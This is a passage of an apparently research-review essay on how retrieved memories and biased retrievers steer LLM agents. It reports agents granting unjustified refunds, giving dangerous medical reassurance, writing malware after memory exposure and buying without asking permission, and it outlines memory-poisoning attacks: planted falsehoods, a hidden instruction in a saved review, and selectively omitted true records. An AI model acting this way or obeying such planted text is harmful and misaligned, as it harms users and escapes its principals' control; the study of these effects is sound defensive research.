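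They first ran the model with explicit instructions to embody a trait in all its tool calls, and again with instructions to do the opposite. The difference between the average activations in the two cases is a *steering vector*, v, which points from (say) patience towards impatience. They then removed the instructions and measured how far the memories alone moved the activations in that direction:

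projection = ((a_memories − a_none) · v) / ‖v‖

Suppose there were only two activations, with v = (3, 4), and the memories shifted them by (2, 1). The projection would be (6 + 4) / 5 = 2. A shift of (4, −3) would have a projection of zero, because it is perpendicular to v. For all five traits, the biased memories produced larger projections than the neutral ones, and the gap grew through the middle and later layers. This suggests that anecdotes about a user's private life affect this model's activations in partly the same way as an instruction to behave like that at work.

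The researchers then tried to reverse the effect in 66 scenarios where biased memories had changed Llama's choice for the worse. Pushing the activations in the direction opposite to v restored the correct value in 49 of them (74%). They calculated v for each scenario from other scenarios about the same trait, so the correction did not rely on the tested scenario's answer.

This is good evidence that the direction controls the setting, but weaker evidence that the memories do their damage through that direction. Because v comes partly from instructions to be careful, adding it might repair a hasty choice whatever had caused it. Support for the second claim comes from the projections and the repair taken together, and so far from a single model.

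The same model's attention, which determines how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next token, suggests a second influence. When the memories were biased, the model attended more to them and less to the request, the tool's description and the settings already filled in. It attended most to memories that shared words with the critical setting. Replacing those words with synonyms reduced Llama's drift from 0.33 to 0.24, so most of the drift did not depend on the shared words.

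### Two partial remedies

The simplest remedy Dabas and colleagues tried was to tell GPT-5.4 to judge the relevance of each memory before filling in the settings and to ignore the irrelevant ones. Its degradation rate fell from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above its rate of 0.07 with neutral memories.

The other remedy changes how memories are selected. A small model, Qwen3-8B, filtered the memories, keeping only those it classified as relevant to the request. On MemDrift, it removed every biased memory, but this was an easy test because the benchmark keeps private life and work strictly apart. Dabas and colleagues therefore wrote 50 harder cases, in which the connection between memory and request takes a few steps of reasoning to see. For example, a memory that the user follows the ethics of Peter Singer matters for planning a meal, because it suggests that the user is a vegetarian. On these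 cases, the filter kept only 61.0% of the relevant memories and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones.

A filter that drops two in five relevant records could easily drop "ask her before spending" too, leaving the purchasing agent no safer than before. Dabas and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from training, which rewards models for using information about a user and rarely penalises them for using it in the wrong context. They suggest training on examples like theirs but did not test this.

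### Agents that copy their own past

Many agents store records of their own work as well as facts about a user. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three such agents, mostly running on GPT-4o mini. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a path for a car, and one identifies attacks on a network. Each retrieves similar past tasks, along with what it did, as examples. The more closely a retrieved task resembled the current one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output. Xiong and colleagues call this *experience-following*.

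The habit can help or hurt, depending on what is in the store. With a fixed set of 100 records, the hospital agent answered 16.9% of questions correctly. When it saved everything it did, accuracy fell to 13.0%. When it saved only work that matched the known right answer, accuracy rose to 38.9%. The driving agent showed the same pattern, with success rates of 40.5%, 32.5% and 50.9% in the same three conditions.

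In a control experiment with the driving agent, Xiong and colleagues let it retrieve the same records as before but replaced the path stored in each one with the correct path. The agent immediately did better. When it saved everything, the gap between the two versions also widened during the run, because each copied mistake became a new record to copy. Longer context can't explain these results, since both versions had the same number of examples of the same tasks.

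Deleting records that had led to poor results raised the hospital agent's accuracy further, to 42.7%. But the benefit depended on a reliable judge of the results. When a language model was the judge, deletion lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, apparently because it removed useful examples.

Deletion may also miss errors that have spread into general advice. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in agents that save rules and summaries. An agent derives a faulty rule from one run, follows it in the next, and then derives it again from the result, so the error can outlast the original record. The paper's alternative saves only what happened and how it turned out, and writes new guidance for each task. Of the memory designs compared, it had the highest overall success on held-out tasks and used the fewest model calls on average.

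An agent can copy a past success correctly and still act badly if the record of success measures the wrong thing. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent three past successes and three past failures, with user ratings. In a customer-service case, the agent's memory included data showing that refunds satisfied customers 99.5% of the time and explaining a policy satisfied them 2% of the time. When a customer then asked what the exchange policy was, the agent refunded the customer's latest order. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing.

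With memories, 71.8% of responses across seven models were unsafe or against the interests of the user or the business. In one run, the judge counted 39 such responses out of 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14 out of 40 for GPT-5. Without memories, there were no such responses.

The instructions were partly responsible for the harm, because the customer-service prompt defines success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 and so rewarded what the agent did. But the version without memories used the same definition and did no harm. The memories added a record of which actions earned high scores, and the agents' mistakes followed that record closely, which would not be expected if the added length alone had caused them. The effect had limits, since Claude Sonnet 4 told the user with the gunshot wound to call emergency services even though the stored ratings counted against that advice.

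Hand-written memories keep an experiment simple but are artificial, so Shao and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a customer-service agent based on Qwen2.5-72B built up its own memories over 100 rounds. Its behaviour on a set of test questions stayed stable until round 60, then abruptly got worse. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before the decline and received a high rating.

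### Refusals after a run of ordinary work

Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, SE-Agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, work through 50 real software problems three times and write down strategies that had worked well. They then gave it 160 requests to write malicious software. The agent refused 99.4% of them without the strategies, but only 54.4% with the strategies in its context. The share of requests for which it produced code that counted as a successful attack rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

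The number of refusals fell from 159 to 87, and the number of successful attacks rose from 1 to 33. But the strategies also made the agent better at its job, raising its success rate on 50 software problems from 46% to 60%.

The comparison can't establish that strategies from ordinary programming made the model less cautious. The first prompt told the model only that it was a helpful coding assistant. The second added the strategies, two headings and repeated encouragement to use what had worked in "successful software engineering tasks". The drop could come from the content of the strategies, the framing, or the amount of text between the model's instructions and the malicious request. A fair test would add an equally long set of irrelevant notes under the same headings.

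Shao and colleagues also tried telling the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide independently. The refusal rate recovered to 66.9%, and the agent solved as many software problems as before. In the cases with user ratings, the same kind of warning cut the unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. Like the warning that Dabas and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, these warnings only partly fixed the problem.

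The coding result resembles *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on insecure code makes it misbehave in unrelated areas. But fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, while SE-Agent's stayed fixed. SE-Agent's memories came from routine bug fixing and included no deliberately bad examples.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar comparison for an agent that only reads. The researchers asked six models 51 political survey questions, had them read long texts by or about political and historical figures, and asked again. Half of the topics leaned conservative and half progressive. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 18.4% and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which the choice of action implied a political position. Grok 4's choices changed in 23.3%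 of these tasks and GPT-5's in 10.1%.

Some of these changes may be noise, since a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice, but their direction is more informative. Conservative texts raised GPT-5's share of conservative answers by 7.2 percentage points, from 21.6%, and progressive texts lowered Grok 4's share by 15.2 points, from 41.3%. Length alone would not shift answers toward the politics of the text. Length did matter, but its effect depended on the content. Reading more conservative text generally produced more change, while progressive texts tended to have their effect early or not at all.

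Geng and colleagues then tested which sentences were responsible. For each survey topic, they used embeddings to find the most closely related sentences in a text, then either blanked those sentences out or supplied them alone. Supplying them alone is almost exactly what a top-k selector does. Blanking them out had no consistent effect, so they conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than its relevant sentences.

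The results for Grok 4 and conservative texts can be read differently, since either the framing alone or a handful of retrieved sentences seems to have been enough to change its answers. The full texts changed its answer in 90.0% of cases, and they still did so in 83.3% with the 50 most relevant sentences blanked out. The ten most relevant sentences alone changed it in 76.7% of cases, and the 50 most relevant alone matched the full texts. With three texts and ten topics, each percentage rests on only about 30 pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its answers much less in every version.

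Deliberate persuasion had larger effects than reading. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated position changed in 54.7% of cases and its actions in 40.6%. When GPT-5 did its own research, only 1.7% of its stated answers changed. Geng and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the research agent saving short excerpts and summaries instead of whole documents.

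### Lessons that agents ignore

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, found that damaging an agent's memories often doesn't change what it does, though it should if memories have so much influence. They tested this with four memory frameworks, 13 models and nine benchmarks.

They distinguished two kinds of memory. *Raw experience* is a record of every observation and action in a past success. *Condensed experience* is a short lesson or rule drawn from such records. They emptied the raw records, shuffled their steps, or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. They emptied or garbled the condensed lessons, or replaced them with irrelevant lessons or strings of meaningless symbols.

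Damaging the raw records usually reduced performance substantially, which agrees with Xiong and colleagues' finding that agents follow past examples. Performance mostly changed little when the lessons were damaged. Larger models did better overall but were no more responsive to their lessons, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a recent and capable model, showed the same pattern.

The oddest result comes from ReasoningBank, a framework that stores lessons but no raw records. Removing the lessons made an agent worse at tasks on websites, but replacing them with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols had a negligible effect. Having a block of text labeled as past experience seems to help, whatever the text is. This makes the missing control in the coding experiment more worrying, because a memory slot might also lower an agent's refusal rate whatever strategies it contains.

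Zhao and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that many lessons are too vague to guide a choice. The second is that the models rely more on what has just happened than on what they have retrieved. In an analysis of Qwen3-32B, the lessons contributed little to the output at any layer, while the record of the current task dominated the later layers. The third is that some tasks don't need retrieved memories. On one benchmark of questions that require combining several facts, the model scored 62% with its memories intact and between 63% and 65% with any part of them damaged.

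### When a memory matters

An average can hide a few strong effects among many weak ones, which may explain why these findings seem to conflict with those of Dabas and colleagues. In *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each memory separately. They took 2,785 lessons that an agent had drawn from household tasks in a text-based game. For each lesson, they returned to the decision that had produced it and compared the model's probabilities for its next action with and without the lesson.

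They measured the change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits for identical sets of probabilities and 1 bit for sets with nothing in common. In a choice between two actions, raising the probability of one from 50% to 75% gives about 0.05 bits, and raising it from 50% to 90% gives about 0.15. Most of the lessons scored close to zero. A small group shifted the probabilities strongly, some towards a good action and others towards a mistake.

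Yin and colleagues also prove that a weak memory can have only a limited effect on the value of a single decision. If a memory moves a fraction α of the probability from some actions to others, the expected value of the decision changes by at most α times the difference in value between the best and worst actions. If that difference is 100 and 3% of the probability moves, the expected value changes by at most 3. A strong memory can change the value more, for better or worse. When the researchers kept only lessons that moved the model in the right direction, the agent did markedly better than when they kept every lesson with a large effect.

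This distribution would explain much of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues tested whatever lessons the frameworks produced, most of which probably had little effect, while Dabas and colleagues searched for memories with a large effect. A selector that returns a few records out of thousands could return either kind, and ranking by similarity doesn't guarantee which.

The studies also measured different things. Zhao and colleagues counted completed tasks, and that count can stay the same even when lessons change the agent's actions, for example if they prevent five failures and cause five others. Their analysis includes cases in which an agent succeeded without its lessons and failed with them, so the lessons did sometimes change what the agent did. For Qwen3-32B on shopping sites, 79% of these failures happened because the lesson drew the agent away from what the user had asked for.

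The tasks also differ in how much feedback they give. In a game or on a website, the agent soon finds out that an action has failed, and the current situation can override a poor memory. An agent gets no such feedback when it chooses a tool setting, such as the depth of a validation check. It chooses once, and several values would work, so a small influence may determine which one it picks. Refusals may be similar, since a coding agent gets no signal from its environment that it should have declined.

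The biased memories in MemDrift were specific anecdotes, which might have made them more like raw experience. But the drift persisted when the memory systems condensed them into general preferences, so the difference between raw and condensed memories explains less than it might seem to. A preference for speed applies to almost any choice between fast and thorough work, whereas a typical lesson may only repeat what the model already knows.

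Two experiments would help to settle the question. One would run MemDrift with Zhao and colleagues' damaged memories and record the tool settings. The other would replace the coding agent's strategies with meaningless symbols and repeat the malicious requests. If the agent still refused only about half of them, the strategies' content would not be the cause, and choosing better strategies would not restore its refusals.

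## How far changing only the retriever can shift a system's output

Most single memories barely change an agent's next action, but a few change it strongly, and a selector can pick out those few. To find the limit of its influence, it helps to treat selection as a control problem. The model, the memory store and the request stay fixed, and only the set S of k memories that enters the context varies. A behaviour is within the selector's reach if at least one choice of S would produce it:

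Reach(x) = { y : p(y | x, S) ≥ θ for some S ⊆ M with |S| = k }

Here x is the request, M is the store, and y is a behaviour such as ordering without asking. The threshold θ might be 0.5 if the behaviour only has to be more likely than not. *Steering by selection* means changing an agent's behaviour by changing only S.

The definition adapts the "reachable output set" from *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), by Bhargava, Looi and colleagues. They borrowed the idea from control theory, the study of how inputs can drive a system to a desired state, and allowed any short text as the input. Adding at most ten well-chosen tokens before a passage from Wikipedia could make models of 7 to 40 billion parameters produce the passage's true next token at least 97% of the time. Sometimes four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely outputs the most likely.

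A selector has much less freedom, because it can only choose among records already in the store. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) also makes controllability depend on what the controller may supply, whether that is a single opening token, part of a sentence, or text added throughout a conversation. Adding a record can extend the selector's reach but not reduce it, because every earlier set of k memories is still available. An agent that never deletes records therefore can't become harder to steer in this sense.

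### An example with six memories

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to take a cautious act, such as asking before it places an order. It is convenient to work with the log-odds of the act, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 when the probability p is 0.5 and rise as the act becomes more likely. In this invented case the log-odds without memories are 2, which is a probability of 0.88. The store contains six memories, and each adds a fixed weight to the log-odds: +1, +0.5, 0, −0.5, −1.5 or −2. The selector returns two of them, i and j:

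log-odds = 2 + wᵢ + wⱼ

The two memories most favourable to caution give 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5, or a 0.97 probability of asking. The two least favourable give 2 − 1.5 − 2 = −1.5, or a probability of 0.18. Changing only which two memories are retrieved can therefore move this agent from asking nearly every time to asking less than one time in five.

Only two of the 15 possible pairs make the agent more likely to go ahead than to ask. If a selector picked pairs at random, the agent's average probability of asking would be 0.70. Ordinary testing could easily miss the worst pair, but someone looking for it would find it quickly. With additive weights, they would only need to sort the memories by weight and take the two lowest. For the store of 300 records mentioned earlier, that means estimating 300 weights instead of testing 44,850 pairs. A store full of harmless records also offers little protection,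 because the worst case depends only on the k most extreme ones.

The number of memories the selector returns matters too:

| Memories returned (k) | Lowest probability of asking | Highest probability of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Putting all six memories in the context removes the selector's influence, but the agent still asks only 38% of the time because the memories together make asking less likely. Making the agent more inclined to ask before it sees any memories would help more. If firm standing instructions raised the log-odds of asking without memories from 2 to 6, the agent would still have a 92% chance of asking with the worst pair of memories.

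### Whether the effects of memories add up

The example assumes that each memory shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, regardless of where it appears and what else is in the context. Some evidence supports this as an approximation. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) removed random sets of sentences from a model's context and recorded how likely the model still was to give its original response. They fitted a weight to each sentence so that the sum of the weights predicted the log-odds of the response. In one case with 98 sentences, 32 random removals were enough for a good fit. Two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of removing both was roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one.

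These weights predicted the effect of new removals at least as well as the alternatives that Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried on three datasets of questions and news summaries, including the similarity between the embeddings of a sentence and the response. A memory's similarity score may therefore be a poor guide to its weight. But the tests used two small models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 mini, and concerned what a model wrote about a text. The results might differ when a model chooses between competing aims.

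Memories that all point the same way probably add up to less than their sum. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of a character answering yes-or-no questions about itself. All the examples fitted one persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. The log-odds that the model's next answer would fit the persona followed the formula

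log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples, b is the model's starting point, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α is a discount. If α were 0, the examples would add up in full. If α were 0.5, four examples would count as only two. The formula's predictions for held-out data had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

The same discount would narrow the range of the probability of asking in the six-memory example. With α = 0.5, the combined weight of two memories is multiplied by 0.71, and the probability runs from 0.38 to 0.96 instead of from 0.18 to 0.97. The choice of memories would still matter a great deal, but the worst pair would make the agent less reckless than it did without the discount.

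Bigelow and colleagues also found that behaviour changed slowly at first, then quickly around a probability of 50%, and then levelled off. Steady changes in log-odds produce this pattern when converted to probabilities, which is why near-certain choices are hard to shift. Their formula covers only small models and two-way choices, and it fits average behaviour better than individual responses. It also does not directly cover contexts whose memories disagree, which are usual when a selector draws on a varied store.

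Two memories don't affect an agent independently when one gives the other its meaning. An agent can justify not asking for permission if it retrieves both "Items on the approved list need no permission" and "this monitor is on the approved list", but not if it retrieves only one of them. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) looked for this kind of dependence in questions that need two pieces of evidence. With Qwen3 8B and GPT-5.2, they found that removing both pieces did far more damage than removing either one, and they describe the interaction as non-additive.

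Additive log-odds could produce the same pattern, though. Suppose a correct answer has log-odds of 3 and each of two pieces of evidence contributes 2. Removing one piece lowers the answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.73, and removing both lowers it to 0.27. Removing both therefore lowers the probability by about three times as much as removing one, even though the two contributions are independent. To demonstrate an interaction, a study would have to compare the changes in log-odds.

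Repetition is another exception. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Koopman, 2026) reports that earlier studies found duplicating a passage word for word does not significantly change whether the answer is correct. Two copies of a note about speed would then have little more effect than one. Effects can also level off early, as when a quarter of the biased memories affected Gemini 3.1 Pro almost as much as the full set. Adding weights is therefore a reasonable first estimate for a few unrelated memories, but it will tend to exaggerate the effect of similar ones and can miss a pair of records that is dangerous only in combination.

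### Retrievers trained to lean

The clearest test of how far changing the retriever can shift a system's output comes from Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*. They kept the language model and the document collection fixed while they changed the retriever, which makes their experiment a control problem with k = 1. They wanted to remove bias from systems that answer questions using public documents, so they did not study agents or memory.

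They used two tasks. In the gender task, the model named one person in reply to 145 questions such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?" In the political task, it chose between a liberal and a conservative statement on each of 200 questions, for example about the minimum wage. They measured *lean* (their word is bias) on a single scale:

b = average of (b₁ − b₂)

For each document or answer, b₁ is 1 if it relates to women or expresses a conservative view, and b₂ is 1 if it relates to men or expresses a liberal view. Otherwise, each is 0. The lean is the average of b₁ minus the average of b₂, so it ranges from −1 (entirely male or liberal) to +1 (entirely female or conservative). A model that named 30 women and 70 men in reply to 100 questions would have a lean of 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40.

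This scale gives three comparable numbers. E is the lean of the documents the retriever ranks first, L is the lean of the model's answers without a document, and R is the lean of its answers with one. The unmodified retriever had an E of −0.25 on gender and −0.43 on politics. Without a document, all six language models favoured men, with L between −0.51 and −0.67. Four of them also leaned strongly liberal, while Google's two Gemma 2 models were close to neutral politically.

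The retriever was GTE-base, an embedding model with 109 million parameters. Kim and colleagues trained it to place each question's embedding closer to documents about women, or to conservative documents, and further from the opposite kind. Heavy training can ruin a retriever's ability to find relevant material, so they either retrained only its last few layers or averaged the new parameters with the old ones. They produced 60 retrievers for each task by varying the settings, then chose 20 per task, spread evenly over the range of bias. They connected each one to all six models, which gave 240 systems.

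For every model, R rose with E in a roughly straight line. Kim and colleagues describe the relationship as

R = s·E + L + ε

where s is the system's sensitivity, here the change in R for each unit of change in E. With a sensitivity of 0.6, moving E by 0.5 would move R by 0.3. The last term, ε, stands for everything else that a document brings with it, such as its quality and relevance. Kim and colleagues call it noise.

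The lines show how far a retriever must lean for the answers to be balanced. For Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model, the required lean was +0.32 on gender and +0.04 on politics. A retriever with about 1/3,700 as many parameters as the model could therefore cancel the lean in the model's answers.

A retriever can change a language model's answer despite their difference in size, because it only has to find a different document to give the model. In one example, the question was what role government should play in the move to renewable energy. When the original retriever returned a passage in favour of using government procurement to promote clean energy, Llama 8B chose the statement supporting public investment. When a retrained retriever returned a Republican text about free markets, it chose the free-market statement. Gemma 9B still chose public investment when given the same Republican text.

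Balancing the answers reduced search quality only slightly. Kim and colleagues measured it on seven standard search tasks using NDCG@1, which rates the relevance of the top result and has a maximum of 1. The original retriever scored 0.526. The retrievers that balanced the gender answers scored between 0.519 and 0.528, and the one that balanced Llama 405B's political answers scored 0.513. Less sensitive models required more extreme retrievers, which lowered search quality more. The one for Llama 8B on politics scored 0.481. A developer who checked only search quality could easily overlook a change of one or two hundredths.

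Kim and colleagues also tried two ways of changing the selection without training. The first amplified the part of a question's embedding that pointed towards the word "female" or "republican". This also moved the answers of the more sensitive models, but it made search worse, lowering the gender score to 0.419 for five of the six models. The second method picked at random among the top three or top eight documents and had no noticeable effect, because most of those documents leaned the same way. A little randomness in a selector may therefore not correct a one-sided list of candidates.

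### Estimating each model's sensitivity

Kim and colleagues plot their lines without listing the slopes, but two points on each line are enough for an estimate. One point is the unmodified retriever, with its lean E₀ and the resulting output lean R₀. The other is the retriever lean E* at which the output is balanced, so R = 0. The slope between them is

s ≈ −R₀ / (E* − E₀)

For Llama 405B on politics, this gives 0.47 / (0.04 + 0.43) = 1.0. The last two columns of the table contain estimates calculated this way from the published averages. Kim and colleagues did not report these estimates, which assume that the unmodified retriever lies on the line fitted to the retrained ones.

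| Model (political task) | Lean without a document (L) | Lean with the original retriever (R₀) | Retriever lean needed for balance (E*) | Estimated sensitivity (s) | Estimated lean when E = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 | 1.0 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.11 | 0.9 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.6 | −0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 | 0.5 | −0.29 |
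| Gemma 2 9B | −0.14 | −0.25 | 0.43 | 0.3 | −0.13 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The figure for Gemma 27B is the least certain because it is calculated from an output lean of only −0.02. Rounding alone could put the true value between about 0.07 and 0.13. On the gender task, the same calculation gives values between 0.8 and 1.1 for all six models.

The political estimates differ by a factor of ten, so the same retriever could greatly change one system's output and leave another's almost unchanged. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because the larger Gemma model has the lower estimate. Sensitivity does rise with size among the Llama models, which Kim and colleagues attribute to larger models being better at following instructions and using context.

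A strong political lean does not necessarily make a model resistant to the retriever's influence. Mistral leaned heavily liberal when given no document, yet it was much more sensitive than Gemma 27B, which had no lean. In an additional test, Qwen 2 7B had a strong political lean and very low sensitivity, and no retriever could balance its answers.

### The effect of having any document at all

The last column of the table complicates the claim that a small retriever overcame the lean of a much larger model. If ε were zero, a model given documents with no average lean should answer as it does without documents, so R should equal L. Llama 405B had a lean of −0.81 without documents, but its estimated R at E = 0 is only −0.04, so the "noise" term ε must be about +0.77. The term is also large and positive for Llama 70B (+0.79), Llama 8B (+0.61) and Mistral (+0.52), which makes it too large and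 too consistent in direction to be noise in the ordinary sense.

With a sensitivity of 1.0, the retriever's political lean of −0.43 accounts for all but 0.04 of the original system's output lean of −0.47, so that lean came almost entirely from the documents. Nearly all of Llama 405B's own lean disappeared once a document was present, and the retriever had to cancel only the remaining 0.04.

The wording of the political prompts may partly explain the result. The model was told to choose the best answer when it had no document, and the best answer "based on the CONTEXT" when it had one. A model that picked the statement its document supported may simply have been following that instruction. Because the comparison changes both the instruction and the document, it can't show how much each contributed. Repeating the task with the second prompt and an irrelevant document would help separate the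 two effects.

The gender prompts contained no such instruction, and the models' own lean persisted more with them. Llama 405B's estimated lean was −0.36 with a neutral retriever (E = 0) and −0.57 without a document. The retriever had to favour women, with a lean of +0.32, to balance the answers. The answers were still highly sensitive to the retriever's lean, perhaps because the question asked for one name and the document usually supplied one. When the retriever returned a passage about Rosa Parks instead of Martin Luther King Jr., Llama 405B named Parks as the civil rights leader.

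The measurements of lean are also approximate. A language model, GPT-4o mini, classified each document's lean. On a sample of political texts, it agreed with human annotators 60% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another only 64% of the time.

The experiment can show only a limited amount about an agent with memory. Each model saw a single document, so the experiment didn't test how competing records combine. In the political task, the model had only two options and could not ask a question or decline to answer. The models date from 2024. Most importantly, the outputs were names and stances. Choosing a conservative statement after reading a conservative text does not show that a model would pursue conservative aims, and the choice may reflect only a prediction of what the user wants.

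### Ten documents and a way to abstain

Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) relaxed two of these restrictions in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*. They gave 16 models the top ten documents instead of one and allowed the models to answer "unknown". In a typical question, a man and a woman are late for a meeting, and the model is asked which of them was the secretary. "Unknown" is correct unless the text supplies the answer.

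Zhang and colleagues varied the collection to contain only stereotypical sentences, only counter-stereotypical ones, or a mixture. They scored each model by subtracting the percentage of counter-stereotyped answers from the percentage of stereotyped ones. On gender questions that didn't contain enough information to answer them, the stereotypical collection raised the scores of all 16 models, from −0.5 to 12.2 for Qwen2.5 72B Instruct and from 2.1 to 9.7 for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. The counter-stereotypical collection lowered the scores of 13 of them. The effect was much weaker when the questions contained enough information.

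These shifts look small next to those in Kim and colleagues' experiment, although the scales and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The option to abstain may have limited them, since an answer of "unknown" doesn't count toward either side. Retrieving more documents did not steadily increase the bias, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the lower relevance of documents further down the list.

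They also compared three general-purpose retrieval methods, one based on keywords and two on embeddings, and found that the choice of method mattered less than the leaning of the collection. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' results, because a new retriever shifts the output only to the extent that it selects different content. Kim and colleagues had trained theirs to do that, while swapping one ordinary retriever for another may leave the leaning of the retrieved content unchanged.

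### Tests on agents

Experiments on agents confirm that retrieval matters, but they measure outcomes other than expressed values. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) compared ways of storing and retrieving conversations on 1,540 questions. Accuracy varied by 20 percentage points between retrieval methods but by only 3 to 8 points between methods of writing memories, so the retrieval method mattered more for this task than how memories were written. This doesn't show that retrieval changes an agent's values, because an agent could remember far more without changing its priorities.

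*Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) comes closer, because it records harmful behaviour as well as usefulness. Across 11 models, increasing the exposure of both helpful and risky memories at the retrieval stage made the agents more useful but also made attacks more successful. This suggests that an agent that hardly responds to its memories would be difficult to steer but would also get little benefit from them.

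Growth of the memory store may also matter. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) built agents' memories from increasingly long histories and gave them the same test requests each time, with writing to memory switched off during the tests. In a preliminary comparison, agents with memory consistently committed more violations than agents without it. Summarising the history did not create the risk unless the agent also retrieved and used the summaries. A larger store gives a selector more sets of memories to choose from, so some increase in risk would be expected, but these tests changed the store's content and can't isolate the effect of selection.

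Yin and colleagues' tests of single lessons come closest to measuring the weights in the six-memory example. They added each lesson to whatever the agent had already retrieved, so the same lesson might have a different effect alongside other memories.

None of these studies varied only the selector's bias and recorded which of two competing aims an agent pursued. For the purchasing agent, such a test would keep the model and the store fixed, train several selectors to favour notes about speed or permission, and count how often the agent asked before spending money. The slope of that rate against the selectors' bias would be the agent's sensitivity for that behaviour. Sensitivities in Kim and colleagues' political task ranged from about 0.1 to 1.0, which is too wide to predict a current agent's value.

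## Steering with true but one-sided memories

A selector can steer an agent even if every record in the memory store is true. The purchasing agent's notes on speed and price were accurate, but they left no room in the context for the rule about permission.

### Falsehoods, hidden instructions and selected truths

Someone who wanted the agent to buy without asking could interfere with its memories in at least three ways:

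- *Falsehood.* A record states that finance has approved the monitor, when it has not.
- *Hidden instruction.* A saved product review contains a line telling assistants to complete orders without confirmation.
- *Selection among truths.* Every record is accurate, and the selector returns only those that favour buying.

Fact-checking can catch the false approval by comparing it with a trusted source. The line in the review is a command, which is neither true nor false, so catching it takes a filter that looks for instructions in what should only be data. The selected records would rightly pass both checks, because nothing is wrong with any of them and the problem is what the agent was not shown.

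Researchers call misleading people with true statements *paltering*. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) measured how well a language model could do this when told to argue for a conspiracy theory using only accurate information. In the conversations where the model complied, it shifted people's beliefs 64% as much as the unrestricted model did. The paper separates the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion, and finds that one may be a weak guide to the other.

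Fabricated evidence can be very persuasive to models. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), a single well-refined piece of fabricated evidence raised GPT-5's belief score for misinformation to 85.4%. A fact-checker might at least detect that such evidence is false.

### Leaving a memory out

The simplest way to bias the selection is to leave out a relevant record. Suppose the user once cancelled an order and told the agent never to buy anything without asking. If the selector skips that record, the context contains no suspicious text and looks exactly as it would if the user had never objected. To detect the omission, an investigator would also need the memory store, and would have to work out which records the selector should have retrieved.

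A missing record can also make a careful agent more confident. Say that 30% of users have made such a correction, and that an honest selector retrieves it 90% of the time. If no correction appears, the agent should lower its estimate to

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) = 0.04

But if someone has altered the selector so that it always hides corrections, the absence of corrections carries no information, and the estimate should stay at 0.30. An agent that trusts the altered selector will be far too sure that its user doesn't mind.

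*AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models were poor at identifying what had been deleted from a document, even when they had the original for comparison. They did worse when fewer pieces were missing, and substantially better when placeholders marked the gaps. An agent reading retrieved memories has no original to compare them with, and the systems described so far don't add placeholders for records ranked below the top k.

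Models also fill gaps with guesses. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that models given deliberately incomplete requests assumed values for the missing facts 41.1% of the time without saying so.

An accurate statement about a gap in a record can mislead a model. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), models judged whether documents were still current, using a record that lacked some links to newer versions. One version of the record stated only that it listed no replacement, which was true. The models caught fewer problems with that line than without it.

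### Epistemic Bias Injection

*Epistemic Bias Injection* (Wu and Saxena, 2025) describes the most detailed attack using one-sided but factual text. It studies question answering from a public collection, not agent memory. The attacker can't alter the retriever, the model or any existing document, and can only publish new passages that the system later collects from the web. Earlier opinion attacks rewrote documents already in the collection.

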